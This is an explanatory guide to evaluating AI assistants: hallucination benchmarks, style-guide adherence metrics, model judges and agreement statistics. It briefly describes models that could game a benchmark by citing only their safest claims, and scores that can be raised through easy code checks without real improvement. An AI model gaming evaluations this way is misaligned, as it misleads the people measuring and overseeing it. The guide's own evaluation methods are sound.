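The extractor leaves out the apology because it makes no claim to check against the help page. Two of the six claims lack support, so the rate for this reply is 33%. The retailer's main metric is the rate per response. This reply is one of 50 bad replies in the team's sample of 1,000, so that rate is 5%.

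The result depends heavily on the extractor. If it shortens the last claim to "Refunds take five working days", the help page appears to support it. If it also omits the offer to take returns in shops, which is in the second half of a sentence, all five remaining claims pass and the reply's rate falls from 33% to zero. Reviewing the verdicts on the extracted claims may not reveal either mistake, so someone has to list the claims in a sample of replies without seeing the extractor's list, then compare the two.

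The extractor also has to replace words such as "it" with what they refer to, because the verifier may see the claim alone. It needs a consistent rule for how finely to split claims, too. Dividing the first claim into three ("returns are possible", "the limit is 30 days", "the period starts at delivery") would lower the rate per claim from 2 in 6 to 2 in 8, though the reply and the rate per response would stay the same.

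### Verifying claims by search

Many questions come without a source document. In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers introduced the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE) to check answers to such questions, along with a question set named LongFact. According to Fan and colleagues, SAFE first splits a response into claims that make sense on their own. For each claim, a model writes a search query, reads the results and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, the model decides whether the results support the claim.

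The search service returns only snippets, a few lines from each web page. This is usually enough for a fact found in any encyclopedia. But if the evidence is in a table or a footnote, SAFE may mark a true claim as unsupported. It may also accept a false claim because a snippet is ambiguous. For example, the snippet "Free returns on all orders" could lead SAFE to accept the claim that every return is free, even if the next line on the page limits the offer to orders over $50.

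The topics in LongFact and FActScore are also well documented on the web. OpenAI reported hallucination rates from 0.6% to 5.7% on questions from the two benchmarks for five of its 2025 models with web browsing enabled. Rates that low leave little room to measure progress, and they are a poor guide to how a model handles obscure subjects.

### Asking about things that do not exist

Another approach needs no evidence about the world. The evaluator invents something and asks the model about it, so that any description the model gives must be made up. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, did this with 62,411 invented terms and names:

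1. To make a new term, they blended parts of real words and put the result into a real phrase. "Enteric" and "macromolecule" gave "entermolecule", which replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry".
2. To make a new name, they joined a common pattern to a rarer word or phrase, as in "Battle for Wagner".
3. They searched a collection of 3.4 billion documents and discarded every term or name that appeared in it.
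4. They put the rest into questions. Some asked whether the thing exists, while others presumed that it does, such as "Where did X take place?"
5. A model judge decided whether each reply abstained. Every other reply counted as a hallucination.

Jung and Gonen also had four annotators label 120 of the replies, and found that the judge agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with one another.

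Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters hallucinated in 16.2% of cases when asked whether something exists and in 33.4% when asked what it means, so a test that only asked "Does X exist?" would have missed many of the hallucinations. Rates also varied widely between models, from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B.

The scoring rule is too strict for some terms, such as "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a model could reasonably explain the phrase as skin inflammation caused by the drug. The rule would still count this answer as a hallucination. A phrase may also be in use somewhere even if it is missing from 3.4 billion documents.

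Jung and Gonen found that the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so a low hallucination rate may partly reflect a general tendency not to answer.

PhantomBench argues that invented concepts can stand in for rare real ones, which are harder to collect. But Fan and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to abstain on short questions about made-up artworks and research papers than on questions about real but obscure ones. They suggest that a real but obscure item leaves enough traces in the training data to make the model guess. The two papers may disagree because they tested different models, or because PhantomBench builds its invented concepts from real parts. Until someone tests both kinds of item on the same models, a good score on invented items is weak evidence of how a model handles rare real ones.

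The retailer can run a small version with more certainty, because it knows every scheme it offers. The team writes 50 questions about schemes that don't exist, such as "Does my Gold Returns Pass cover sale items?", and 50 about real schemes that few customers use. An assistant fails the first set if it invents terms for the made-up schemes. The second set is needed because an assistant could pass the first by denying that any scheme exists.

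### HalluHard

HalluHard, the benchmark that Fan and colleagues built, combines long answers, obscure subjects and conversations with several turns. It has 950 opening questions:

- 250 are about law. Most come from an existing set of verified questions, and a model wrote 50 more based on past California bar exams.
- 250 are about research. Half draw on papers with more than 1,000 citations and half on papers with between 5 and 30.
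- 250 are about medical guidelines published before 2023.
- 200 ask for computer code in Python, Scala, R or Elixir.

After each of the first two replies, a second model plays the user and asks a follow-up question based on the conversation so far. The tested model therefore writes three replies per conversation. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources in the text for factual claims, so that the grader can check those sources.

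For law, research and medicine, the grading has four steps:

1. A model extracts claims that have both a citation and content to check. The evaluation uses five claims from each reply, chosen at random.
2. Another model searches for evidence. It can search up to five times for each claim and stops when it has enough.
3. Software opens the web pages and PDFs that look most useful and keeps the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
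4. A model judge decides whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. If the judge can't decide, a model that can search the web itself takes over.

An example from HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* shows why the grader needs to check both that a cited source exists and that it supports the claim. A reply cites the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper is real and the citation is accurate, so a grader that only looked up the title would have passed the claim. But the paper contradicts it, because SimpleQA excludes questions whose answers change over time.

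The first step leaves out claims without citations, so the judge never checks them. A model that doesn't follow the instruction and cites only its safest claims could get a lower hallucination rate than one that cites every claim.

Code needs different treatment because a reply may define its own function and then use it, and a web search for that function would find nothing. The judge therefore reads the whole reply and looks for software packages that don't exist, imports of things a package doesn't contain, and calls to functions or options that must have been made up. The reply fails if it has even one of these faults.

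### How well the judge agrees with people

To test the judge, two postgraduate students extracted and labelled more than 120 claims from ten replies to research questions. This took about ten hours because they first had to understand the cited papers. Fan and colleagues then compared three automatic graders with the students' shared labels.

| Comparison | Does the source exist? | Does it support the claim? |
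|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search, with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

All three graders were good at telling whether a source exists but worse at telling whether it supports the claim. HalluHard's judge agreed most closely with the students on whether sources supported claims, and it cost about a third as much as the OpenAI model.

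The sample is too small to rank the graders with much confidence. The percentages suggest a sample of about 100 claims, which would mean HalluHard's judge beat SAFE by six claims. Claims from the same reply often share a source and a subject, so 100 claims from ten replies carry less information than 100 from separate replies.

The gap between the judge and human performance may also be larger than five points, because the judge had an easier set than the students if the shared labels leave out claims on which the students disagreed. All ten replies were about research, so the figures are weak evidence of how accurate the judge would be on a court ruling or a medical guideline.

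### The effect of web search

Fan and colleagues tested two models from late 2025 with and without web search. The figures for law, research and medicine are shares of claims, and those for code are shares of replies.

| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
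| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Code | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter, but these averages are hard to interpret because they mix two kinds of rate. Two of the eight individual rates rose slightly, GPT-5.2's for law and Opus 4.5's for code. Both rises could be due to chance, since the rates are based on about 1,500 claims and 600 replies.

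Search was most effective at preventing citations of sources that don't exist or don't match their description. On the research questions, the share of claims with such citations fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. Sources that didn't support the claim remained much more common, at 51.6% for GPT-5.2 and 29.5% for Opus 4.5. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. A model may therefore have found the right paper and guessed its contents.

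Opus 4.5 also cited more encyclopedic sources, while GPT-5.2 found more research papers. Some of Opus 4.5's lead may come from choosing sources that are easier to read rather than from being more careful with the same source, though choosing easier sources would also help a user.

The 84% hallucination rate for Opus 4.5 on research questions includes true claims with wrong citations, so it can't be read as the share of claims that were false. Without search, the model had to recall its citations from memory. Part of the improvement from search must therefore come from better citations rather than more accurate claims, and the published rates don't separate the two.

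This also helps explain how models of the same generation could score about 1% on LongFact and more than 50% on HalluHard. HalluHard asks about more obscure material and requires the cited source, not just any web page, to support the claim.

Letting a model reason for longer had a less consistent effect. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with the most. Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every level. More reasoning also tended to produce longer replies with more claims. The benchmark samples five claims from each reply regardless of length, so a model that halved its rate but made twice as many claims would leave the reader with just as many errors.

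### Errors that carry over

A model sees its own earlier replies when it writes the next one, so a mistake can spread through a conversation. In HalluHard, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first replies reappeared later, depending on the model. The hallucination rate rose from turn to turn for legal questions but fell for code. Fan and colleagues attribute the fall to users starting with a broad request and moving on to small fixes, which leave the model less to invent.

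Suppose the retailer's assistant wrongly says that a customer has 60 days to return a coat, and the customer asks, "So I have until 9 March?" If the assistant says yes, it makes a second error that follows from the first. The team should mark such repeated errors and report results for first replies separately. It can also correct the first reply in the saved conversation and run the follow-up question again. If the assistant then gives the right date, the first error probably caused the second.

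A test with only opening questions would miss this. Checking each reply against the help pages catches both errors, but a judge that treats the earlier conversation as evidence may accept the second error.

### Missing sources and recent events

A search that finds nothing doesn't show that a claim is false. The source may be behind a paywall or in a file the grader can't read. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini's results with web search because their grader couldn't open the links that Google's service returned. Had they counted those claims as unsupported, Gemini's score on the leaderboard would have been worse because of a fault in the grader.

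The retailer should therefore keep "contradicted" and "not found" as separate verdicts, as in the kettle example, because they need different fixes. If the shops do accept returns, the team should add that to the help page. If the assistant keeps giving the wrong start date for refunds, the team has to change the assistant.

A judge can also reject a true claim because it is newer than the judge's training data. *We Called a Real Release a Hallucination* (Churchill, 2026) describes such a case at Workloft, a small company that uses AI to filter the news. In August 2026, the filter picked out an announcement by Anthropic about a standard for controlling laboratory equipment. A second AI agent dismissed it as a likely hallucination, partly because a detail about a quantum computer's laser seemed implausible, but Anthropic's page confirmed that the announcement was real.

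An earlier panel of model judges at the same company unanimously rejected a real research finding because its dates were later than their training data. The false rejections stopped after the company gave the judges the current date. These anecdotes from one company don't show how often the problem occurs, but the remedies take very little effort.

The retailer's judge could make the same mistake about a product launched last week or a returns deadline extended for Christmas. Its prompt should include the date of the conversation and the help pages as they stood when the assistant replied, and tell it to decide from those pages alone. The team needs to save a copy of the pages with each reply, because someone may edit them before the judge checks the reply. The judge shouldn't search the web for these claims, since it might find another shop's returns policy or an old copy of the retailer's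 own.

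## Measuring adherence to a style guide

A reply can match the help page in every detail and still break the retailer's style guide. It might run to 200 words, answer a furious customer with a joke, or give a deadline as 03/09, which some customers will read as 9 March and others as 3 September.

Organisations write style guides for people, who use common sense to interpret vague rules. An editor who has read hundreds of a company's letters knows what the company means by "write warmly". A grader has only the wording of the rule, so the team has to spell out which replies the rule covers and what counts as a breach. Commey gives the example of a support chatbot that should be "helpful". In testable terms, that might mean replying within five seconds, giving steps the customer can act on and avoiding jargon.

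### From a guide to a list of rules

Style rules differ in what the grader has to see. Code can check length, banned words and capital letters in headings from the reply alone. Other rules depend on context. For example, "Your parcel was damaged" is acceptable if nobody knows who damaged it, but evasive if the retailer's own driver dropped it. A few rules, such as being warm but not familiar, require judging the whole text, because one friendly phrase may be welcome where five would be irritating.

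One line in a guide often mixes these kinds. "Keep replies to complaints short and sincere" combines a word limit with a judgement about tone, so the team splits it into two rules. For each rule, it then writes down when the rule applies, what passes, what fails and what takes priority in a conflict. The entry for active voice might look like this:

- **Rule:** Use the active voice, unless nobody knows who did the action.
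- **Applies when:** The reply reports something that the retailer, the courier or the customer did.
- **Passes:** "We sent your refund on Monday." "Your parcel was damaged on its way to you" also passes if the retailer doesn't know who damaged it.
- **Fails:** "Your refund was sent on Monday."
- **Gives way to:** The rule on tone. "You typed the wrong postcode" is active but sounds like an accusation, so the assistant may write "The postcode was typed incorrectly."

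The retailer's guide has 12 rules. Code can check rules 1 to 6, checking rules 7 to 10 requires context, and rules 11 and 12 concern the whole reply.

| Rule | Applies to | Passes | Fails | Gives way to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. At most 120 words | Every reply | 84 words | 131 words | Rule 9 |
| 2. No exclamation marks | Every reply | "Your parcel is on its way." | "Your parcel is on its way!" | Product names that contain one |
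| 3. No "kindly", "as per" or "valued customer" | Every reply | "Please send the form." | "Kindly send the form." | Quotations from the customer |
| 4. Only the first word of a heading has a capital | Replies with a heading | "How to return a coat" | "How To Return A Coat" | Names such as "Click and Collect" |
| 5. Dates give the day, then the month in words | Replies with a date | "by 9 March" | "by 03/09" | Nothing |
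| 6. Link text describes the page | Replies with a link | "the returns form" | "click here" | Nothing |
| 7. Active voice unless the actor is unknown | Replies that report an action | "We sent your refund." | "Your refund was sent." | Rule 11 |
| 8. Acknowledge the problem first | Replies to complaints | "I'm sorry the lid arrived cracked. You can…" | "You can return it within 30 days. Sorry about the lid." | Nothing |
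| 9. Give the next step | Replies to customers who need to do something | "Fill in the returns form to get a label." | "You can return it." | Nothing |
| 10. Apologise only for the retailer's or courier's faults | Replies with an apology | "I'm sorry we sent the wrong size." | "I'm sorry you ordered the wrong size." | Nothing |
| 11. Warm but not familiar | Every reply | "I'm sorry about the lid. I can help you get a refund." | "Oh no, poor you! Let's sort you out, hun." | Nothing |
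| 12. Answer before giving details | Replies to questions | "Yes, within 30 days. You will need…" | "Our returns policy has several parts…" | Rule 8 |

Accuracy takes priority over all 12. A reply should exceed 120 words if it would otherwise have to leave out a condition on a refund.

Writing an example that fails each rule can show which rules in the guide are redundant. A team that tries this for "be professional" may find that every example it thinks of already breaks the rule on tone or the rule on banned phrases. Keeping "be professional" as a separate rule would then count the same fault twice.

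### When two rules conflict

When two rules in a style guide conflict and the guide doesn't say which takes priority, no reply can fully comply. Suppose a customer writes, "My kettle arrived with a cracked lid. How do I get a refund?" Rule 12 requires the reply to start with the answer, but rule 8 requires it to start with an acknowledgement. If 150 of 1,000 customers complain and ask a question in the same message, even a perfect assistant could fully comply with the guide in only 85% of its replies. The team might spend weeks trying to fix the assistant when it needs to fix the guide.

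Conflicting rules can also make the assistant perform worse. Commey compared task-specific prompts with a generic "improved" prompt that added general rules. The 50 test cases covered extracting details from text (20), answering from documents (15) and following instructions (15). With the generic prompt, the pass rate of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, rose by about 13 percentage points on following instructions but fell from 100% to 90% on extraction and from 93.3% to 80% on answering from documents. Commey then tested four versions of the prompt to find the cause of the declines. Wrapping the task in a "helpful assistant" instruction made no difference, but the general rules lowered performance because they conflicted with the specific ones.

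Each of those changes amounts to only two cases, so the study is weak evidence of how large the effect is. It is still a reason for the retailer to rerun all its checks whenever it adds a style rule to the assistant's instructions. A new rule such as "always be concise" might improve the length of replies but reduce the number that give the next step, without the retailer noticing.

### Text linters and code checks

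A text linter is a program that searches prose for patterns and reports where it finds them. The team lists its banned phrases and patterns in a file, and the linter checks thousands of replies against it in seconds.

The rules still need more care than they seem to. Some programs count "30-day" as one word and others as two, so a reply of 120 words can pass a length check in one tool and fail it in another. A check for capital letters in headings needs a list of names, or it will flag "How to use Click and Collect". A check for exclamation marks has to allow names such as "Snap!", a board game. Each exception is easy to add once somebody has read the text that was wrongly flagged.

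Code is much worse at rules that depend on context. A simple check for the passive voice looks for a form of "be" followed by a word ending in "-ed". It flags "We are delighted", which isn't passive in any way that matters to a customer, and misses "Your refund was sent". A list of irregular verbs would fix the second mistake. But no pattern can determine whether the retailer knows who damaged a parcel. The linter can still save money by picking out sentences for a model judge to read, as long as the team also samples the sentences the linter passes.

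Researchers use the same kind of check to compare models. IFEval, which Google researchers published in 2023, contains about 500 prompts with 25 types of instruction that code can verify, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning a keyword at least three times. It reports both the share of instructions that a model follows and the share of prompts on which the model follows every instruction. Each score has a strict and a loose version. The loose version allows harmless extras, such as an opening line like "Sure, here it is", that would cause a failure under the strict version.

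IFEval is now mostly of historical interest. A model can learn the types of instruction in a well-known test without getting better at following new ones. IFBench therefore tests whether precision on familiar instructions carries over to unfamiliar ones. It uses 58 constraints that code can verify and that Artificial Analysis describes as "out-of-domain". Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists IFBench among its additional evaluations, outside the nine that make up its main index of model ability.

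A good IFBench score is worth looking for when choosing a model, because a retailer's guide will contain rules that no developer trained for. But the score is weak evidence of how well the assistant will follow this particular guide. In both benchmarks, the prompt includes only constraints that apply to that answer. The retailer's assistant gets all 12 rules with every question and has to work out which ones are relevant. A model might write exactly three paragraphs when asked to and still fail to treat "Third time I've ordered this, third time it's late" as a complaint.

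### Model judges: one rule or the whole guide

Checking six of the retailer's rules requires reading the text, and a model judge usually does this. The team can give the judge the whole guide and ask it to list breaches, or give it one rule at a time.

Judging a reply against the whole guide takes only one call, and the judge can detect when two rules conflict. But it may overlook some rules, or let one obvious fault affect its verdict on others. For example, a reply's cold tone may lead the judge to mark down its structure too. Human evaluators also do this. In one study, they merged several criteria into a few overall impressions.

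Judging one rule at a time takes 6,000 calls for the same replies. Each verdict is easier to check, and the team can change one rule without affecting the verdicts on the others. But a judge that sees only rule 12 will fail a reply for apologising before it answers, even when an exception allows it, so each rule's prompt has to include its exceptions. The prompt should also contain the customer's message, a passing example and a failing one, and ask for one of three verdicts: pass, fail or does not apply. If the judge has to quote the words that break the rule, code can confirm that those words appear in the reply.

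Some evidence suggests that model judges can apply narrow, observable criteria reasonably well. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues turned 26 existing benchmarks and expert advice into 809 metrics. Each metric pairs one observable behaviour with a note of whether it is good or bad for the user. A model judge scored 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models, six per metric for each model. In the cases that human experts reviewed, their majority verdict matched the judge's 83.3% of the time. Chance alone would have produced agreement about half the time, judging by the reported chance-corrected score of 0.667.

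That benchmark concerns users' wellbeing, so the judge's accuracy on it may not carry over to style. Even if it did, one disagreement in six would be too many for rules that the assistant rarely breaks. If the experts are right and the judge makes mistakes at that rate in both directions, an assistant that follows a rule in 97% of its replies would appear to follow it in about 81%. The team has to check the judge against staff labels for each rule before relying on its results.

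Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also assessed desirable and undesirable behaviour separately. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the undesirable ones in only 53.1%, and they differed from one another much more in what they avoided. A style guide can likewise require an acknowledgement or a next step and prohibit exclamation marks or certain phrases. An empty reply would satisfy the prohibitions without meeting the requirements.

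### Adherence per rule and per response

Suppose the assistant follows each of the 12 rules in 97% of its replies. That sounds close to perfect. If every rule applies to every reply and breaches of different rules are independent, the share of replies that follow all 12 is

0.97^12 = 0.69

so nearly a third of customers receive a reply with at least one breach. A longer guide makes this worse. With 30 rules at 97% each, only 40% of replies would comply fully. To get 95% of replies through a 12-rule guide, the assistant would need to follow each rule about 99.6% of the time.

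In practice, not every rule applies to every reply, and models break some rules more often than others. In this example, the team grades 1,000 replies and finds 360 breaches.

| Rule | Replies it applies to | Breaches | Adherence where it applies | Adherence over all 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Length | 1,000 | 40 | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| 2. Exclamation marks | 1,000 | 5 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
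| 3. Banned phrases | 1,000 | 15 | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| 4. Heading capitals | 40 | 10 | 75.0% | 99.0% |
| 5. Dates | 300 | 6 | 98.0% | 99.4% |
| 6. Link text | 400 | 20 | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| 7. Active voice | 500 | 50 | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| 8. Acknowledgement first | 200 | 40 | 80.0% | 96.0% |
| 9. Next step | 600 | 60 | 90.0% | 94.0% |
| 10. Apologies | 250 | 10 | 96.0% | 99.0% |
| 11. Warm but not familiar | 1,000 | 80 | 92.0% | 92.0% |
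| 12. Answer first | 800 | 24 | 97.0% | 97.6% |

The last column averages exactly 97%. If breaches are independent, multiplying its 12 figures together again gives about 69% of replies with no breach. But breaches can cluster, as hallucinated claims do. The true share could be as low as 64%, if every breach fell in a different reply, or as high as 92%, if all the other breaches fell in the 80 replies that break the rule on tone.

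Suppose the team finds no breach in 760 of 1,000 replies. The response-level rate is then 76%, and the other 240 replies average 1.5 breaches each. The breaches cluster more than they would if they were independent, perhaps because a long, rambling reply tends to both bury the answer and omit the next step. Reading the replies with three or four breaches may reveal one cause that the team can fix.

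The response-level rate shows how many customers receive a flawed reply, and the rule-level rates show what to repair. The response-level rate is also more sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly fails 2% of clean replies on each of the six rules it checks, and those errors are independent, about 11% of flawless replies will appear to have a breach.

### Replies to which a rule does not apply

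Only 40 of the 1,000 replies have a heading, and ten of those break the rule on capitals, so the assistant gets 75% of its headings right. If the grader also counts the 960 replies without a heading as passes, adherence rises to 99%, which hides what may be the assistant's worst result on any rule.

The size of the distortion depends on how often the rule applies. If a is the share of replies to which it applies and r is adherence in those replies, the inflated score is

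1 − a × (1 − r)

For the acknowledgement rule, a is 0.2 and r is 0.8, which gives 96%. The score can also change without any change in the assistant. If complaints rise from 20% to 40% of messages after Christmas and the assistant handles them as before, the inflated score falls to 92%, and a manager could easily blame the latest release for the drop.

Counting rules where they don't apply also inflates the overall average. Counting every rule for every reply gives 97%, but the assistant complied in 94.9% of the 7,090 cases in which a rule applied. The average of the 12 rates in the "where it applies" column is lower still, at 92.3%, because it gives the rule on headings as much weight as the rule on length. A report could call any of these three figures "style adherence", so it has to state which one it uses. The share of replies with no breach avoids the problem, since a reply can't break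 a rule that doesn't apply to it.

Leaving out inapplicable replies makes the sample smaller. Thirty passes out of 40 are consistent with a long-run rate from about 60% to 86%. If headings matter to the retailer, the team can write more questions that call for them and report the results separately from those for ordinary traffic.

Allowing a "does not apply" verdict also means the judge can wrongly exclude replies that a rule covers. Suppose 40 of 200 replies to complaints break a rule, but the judge doesn't recognise 50 of the complaints because they are mildly worded, such as "I had expected it by Friday". The assistant probably struggled with the same messages, so 30 of the 40 breaches might be among them. Measured adherence would then rise from 80% to 93%, with ten breaches in the 150 recognised complaints. The team can reduce this risk by labelling complaints from the customer's message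 alone, without looking at the reply. A sudden increase in "does not apply" verdicts is also worth investigating.

### Counting features and judging tone

The following reply to the customer with the cracked kettle would pass every code check in the guide:

> You should have checked the lid before you signed for the parcel. Return the kettle by 9 March. Use the returns form. We will decide whether you deserve a refund.

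The reply is short, uses the active voice, has no exclamation marks or banned phrases, writes the date correctly and describes its link. But it is rude because it blames the customer, which the code does not measure.

The retailer can check whether replies that pass its code checks are also more likely to pass the rule on tone. Suppose 910 of the 1,000 replies pass all six code checks, and 72 of them (7.9%) fail on tone. Of the 90 that fail at least one code check, eight (8.9%) fail on tone. The team could then infer almost nothing about a reply's warmth from the fact that it passed the code checks. Yet six of the 12 rules are code checks, so they make up half of any average across the rules. They are also the easiest rules to satisfy without improving anything a customer would notice, which matters once a team starts tuning a model to its score.

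Artificial Analysis separates measured characteristics from judged traits in AA-PersonalityBench, its benchmark of how models communicate rather than whether they are correct. The benchmark has 21 measured communication characteristics and 30 judged personality traits, which it combines into eight indexes. A reader who doubts a measurement, such as the number of words in a sentence, can repeat it, but checking a judgement, such as whether the sentence is kind, requires examining the trait's definition and the judge. Listing the two separately stops many reliable counts from making a few uncertain judgements look more certain than they are.

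*Feedback Forensics* (2025) takes a related approach with an open toolkit for measuring models' personality traits. One reason for building it was an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which drew criticism for wordy answers full of emoji on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers and vote for the better one. The paper argues that better tools could make such changes in personality easier to see. Code could have detected the emoji and the length of the answers, but that would not have shown whether they made the model seem friendly or tiresome.

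Tests of this kind describe a model's manner, but they don't establish what manner the retailer should choose. A bank and a shop that sells party games will want different amounts of humour. The style guide specifies the manner the retailer wants, and the team then has to measure how far the model departs from it.

The rule "warm but not familiar" works best as two judgements. The judge first decides whether the reply shows concern for the customer's situation, then whether it uses slang, pet names or jokes that assume a friendship. If 80 replies fail the rule, 55 might be cold, 20 too familiar, and five both, such as "Nice try, mate, but no refund." With a single verdict on tone, a team would see only 80 failures and might tell the assistant to be friendlier, which would help with the cold replies but probably make more replies too familiar.

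### When a developer retires its style rules

OpenAI has moved away from detailed style rules for its own models. It publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants them to behave. An earlier version, introduced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, had one section on a warm, empathetic default manner and another on formatting, such as when to use bullet points. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

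The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec drops most of the detailed guidance on style. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), citing the changelog, reports that style should now depend more on users' preferences. Some firmer defaults remain. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) gives the example of approaching questions objectively. A user can ask the model to argue for one side, but the model shouldn't choose a side based on a guess about what the user would like.

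Evaluators can still test a default like that with a pair of prompts, one that asks for a particular view and one that only hints at the user's opinion. An instruction such as "adapt to what this person prefers" is much harder to score. The same three bullet points may suit one user and annoy another, so the grader needs evidence of what each user wanted, such as earlier messages or saved preferences. Two evaluators with different evidence could reasonably score the same reply differently.

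The retailer's guide still applies after the change. Under the Model Spec, developers direct their own applications within limits that OpenAI sets, and Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change. The retailer's ban on exclamation marks is a developer instruction, and code can still check it. But a retailer that relied on OpenAI's default style for anything its own guide left out now has less published detail to work from. It should write down the defaults it cares about. It should also measure what the model does, since OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec.

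Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that the material OpenAI removed as style included kindness, curiosity and love of humanity, which are more than stylistic preferences. The objection is partly relevant to the retailer too, because contempt for a customer is a fault under any guide, whereas capitalization in headings is a matter of house style. Warmth therefore needs its own line in the results, as insults do.

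Mowshowitz also describes how the Model Spec ranks its rules. Some change only when a user explicitly overrides them, while others are weak defaults that context alone can change. The retailer could mark its own rules the same way. The ban on exclamation marks might hold whatever the customer says. The acknowledgement could be a default that the model drops when a customer writes, "No apologies, please. Just tell me the date."

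A breach can also be justified. Suppose an editor reviews the 40 replies that broke the acknowledgement rule and finds that in 12 of them the customer had asked for just the answer. Failing those replies would penalise the assistant for doing what the customer wanted. The team can add an exception for such requests. The rule then applies to 188 replies instead of 200 and has 28 breaches, for an adherence rate of 85%.

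The editor should have to point to the words in the customer's message that justify each exception. Otherwise an editor could excuse any breach by saying "the assistant used its judgement", and the score would rise without any change in the replies. The team can separately count justified breaches that are too unusual to turn into an exception. If the same kind keeps appearing, the rule probably needs rewriting.

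## Checking an automatic grader against human labels

A model judge's mistakes affect any rate the team reports. Suppose the retailer adds a criterion that replies must not talk down to the customer, and a model judge flags 300 of 10,000 replies, or 3%. The true rate could be much lower or higher. To estimate it, the team needs the judge's sensitivity (the share of violations it flags) and specificity (the share of clean replies it passes). The team can measure both by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels.

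### Drawing and labelling the sample

If about 1.3% of replies break the rule, a random sample of 300 will contain about four violations. A judge that catches three of them could have a sensitivity anywhere from 30% to 95%.

The team gets more from its labels by having staff read all 300 flagged replies and a random 700 of the 9,700 that the judge passed. Suppose they confirm 103 of the flags and find two violations among the 700. Each of the 700 stands for about 14 replies that the judge passed, so the two violations suggest that the judge missed about 28 in all. Its estimated sensitivity is 103 ÷ (103 + 28), or 79%. Without this weighting, the estimate would be 103 ÷ 105, or 98%.

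Even the weighted estimate depends on just two missed violations, and the true figure could be between about 51% and 93%. The team therefore needs more violations from sources that don't depend on the judge, such as customer complaints, notes from error analysis and replies to provocative questions. Violations from these sources may be easier or harder to spot than ordinary ones, so the team reports the judge's sensitivity on them separately.

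The whole check has seven steps:

1. Draw the sample and write a labelling guideline with examples that pass and fail.
2. Have two people label every reply independently, without seeing the judge's verdict. The audit *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the verdict, which pulls people towards agreeing with it.
3. Measure how well the two people agree before they discuss anything. Then discuss the disputed replies, revise the guideline and label a fresh batch.
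4. Split the settled labels at random. Use one part to improve the judge's prompt and hold out the rest. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, notes that systems built on model judges rarely keep the two apart.
5. Compare the judge with the held-out labels once the prompt is final. If the team edits the prompt after seeing the result, it needs new held-out labels.
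6. Record the judge's exact version, prompt and settings.
7. Repeat the check when the judge, the guideline or the assistant changes.

### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two annotators label 1,000 randomly chosen replies. Each flags 15, but they flag only five of the same ones.

| | Second annotator flags | Second annotator passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator flags | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| First annotator passes | 10 | 975 | 985 |
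| Total | 15 | 985 | 1,000 |

The two annotators agree on 980 of the 1,000 replies (98%), but on only five of the 25 that at least one of them flagged. Someone who passed every reply without reading it would agree with each annotator 98.5% of the time, more often than the annotators agree with each other.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

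If each annotator flagged 1.5% of replies at random, both would flag a given reply with probability 0.015 × 0.015 and both would pass it with probability 0.985 × 0.985. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.97045, so

kappa = (0.98 − 0.97045) ÷ (1 − 0.97045) = 0.32

Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1, and the person who passed everything would get 0.

Kappa also depends on how common violations are in the sample. Suppose two annotators each catch 80% of violations and pass 98% of clean replies, with independent errors. Their kappa is about 0.26 if 1.3% of replies are violations and 0.63 if half are, even though their skill is the same. A sample with extra violations therefore gives a higher kappa than ordinary traffic would. The team should publish the four counts from the table along with kappa so that readers can see what produced it.

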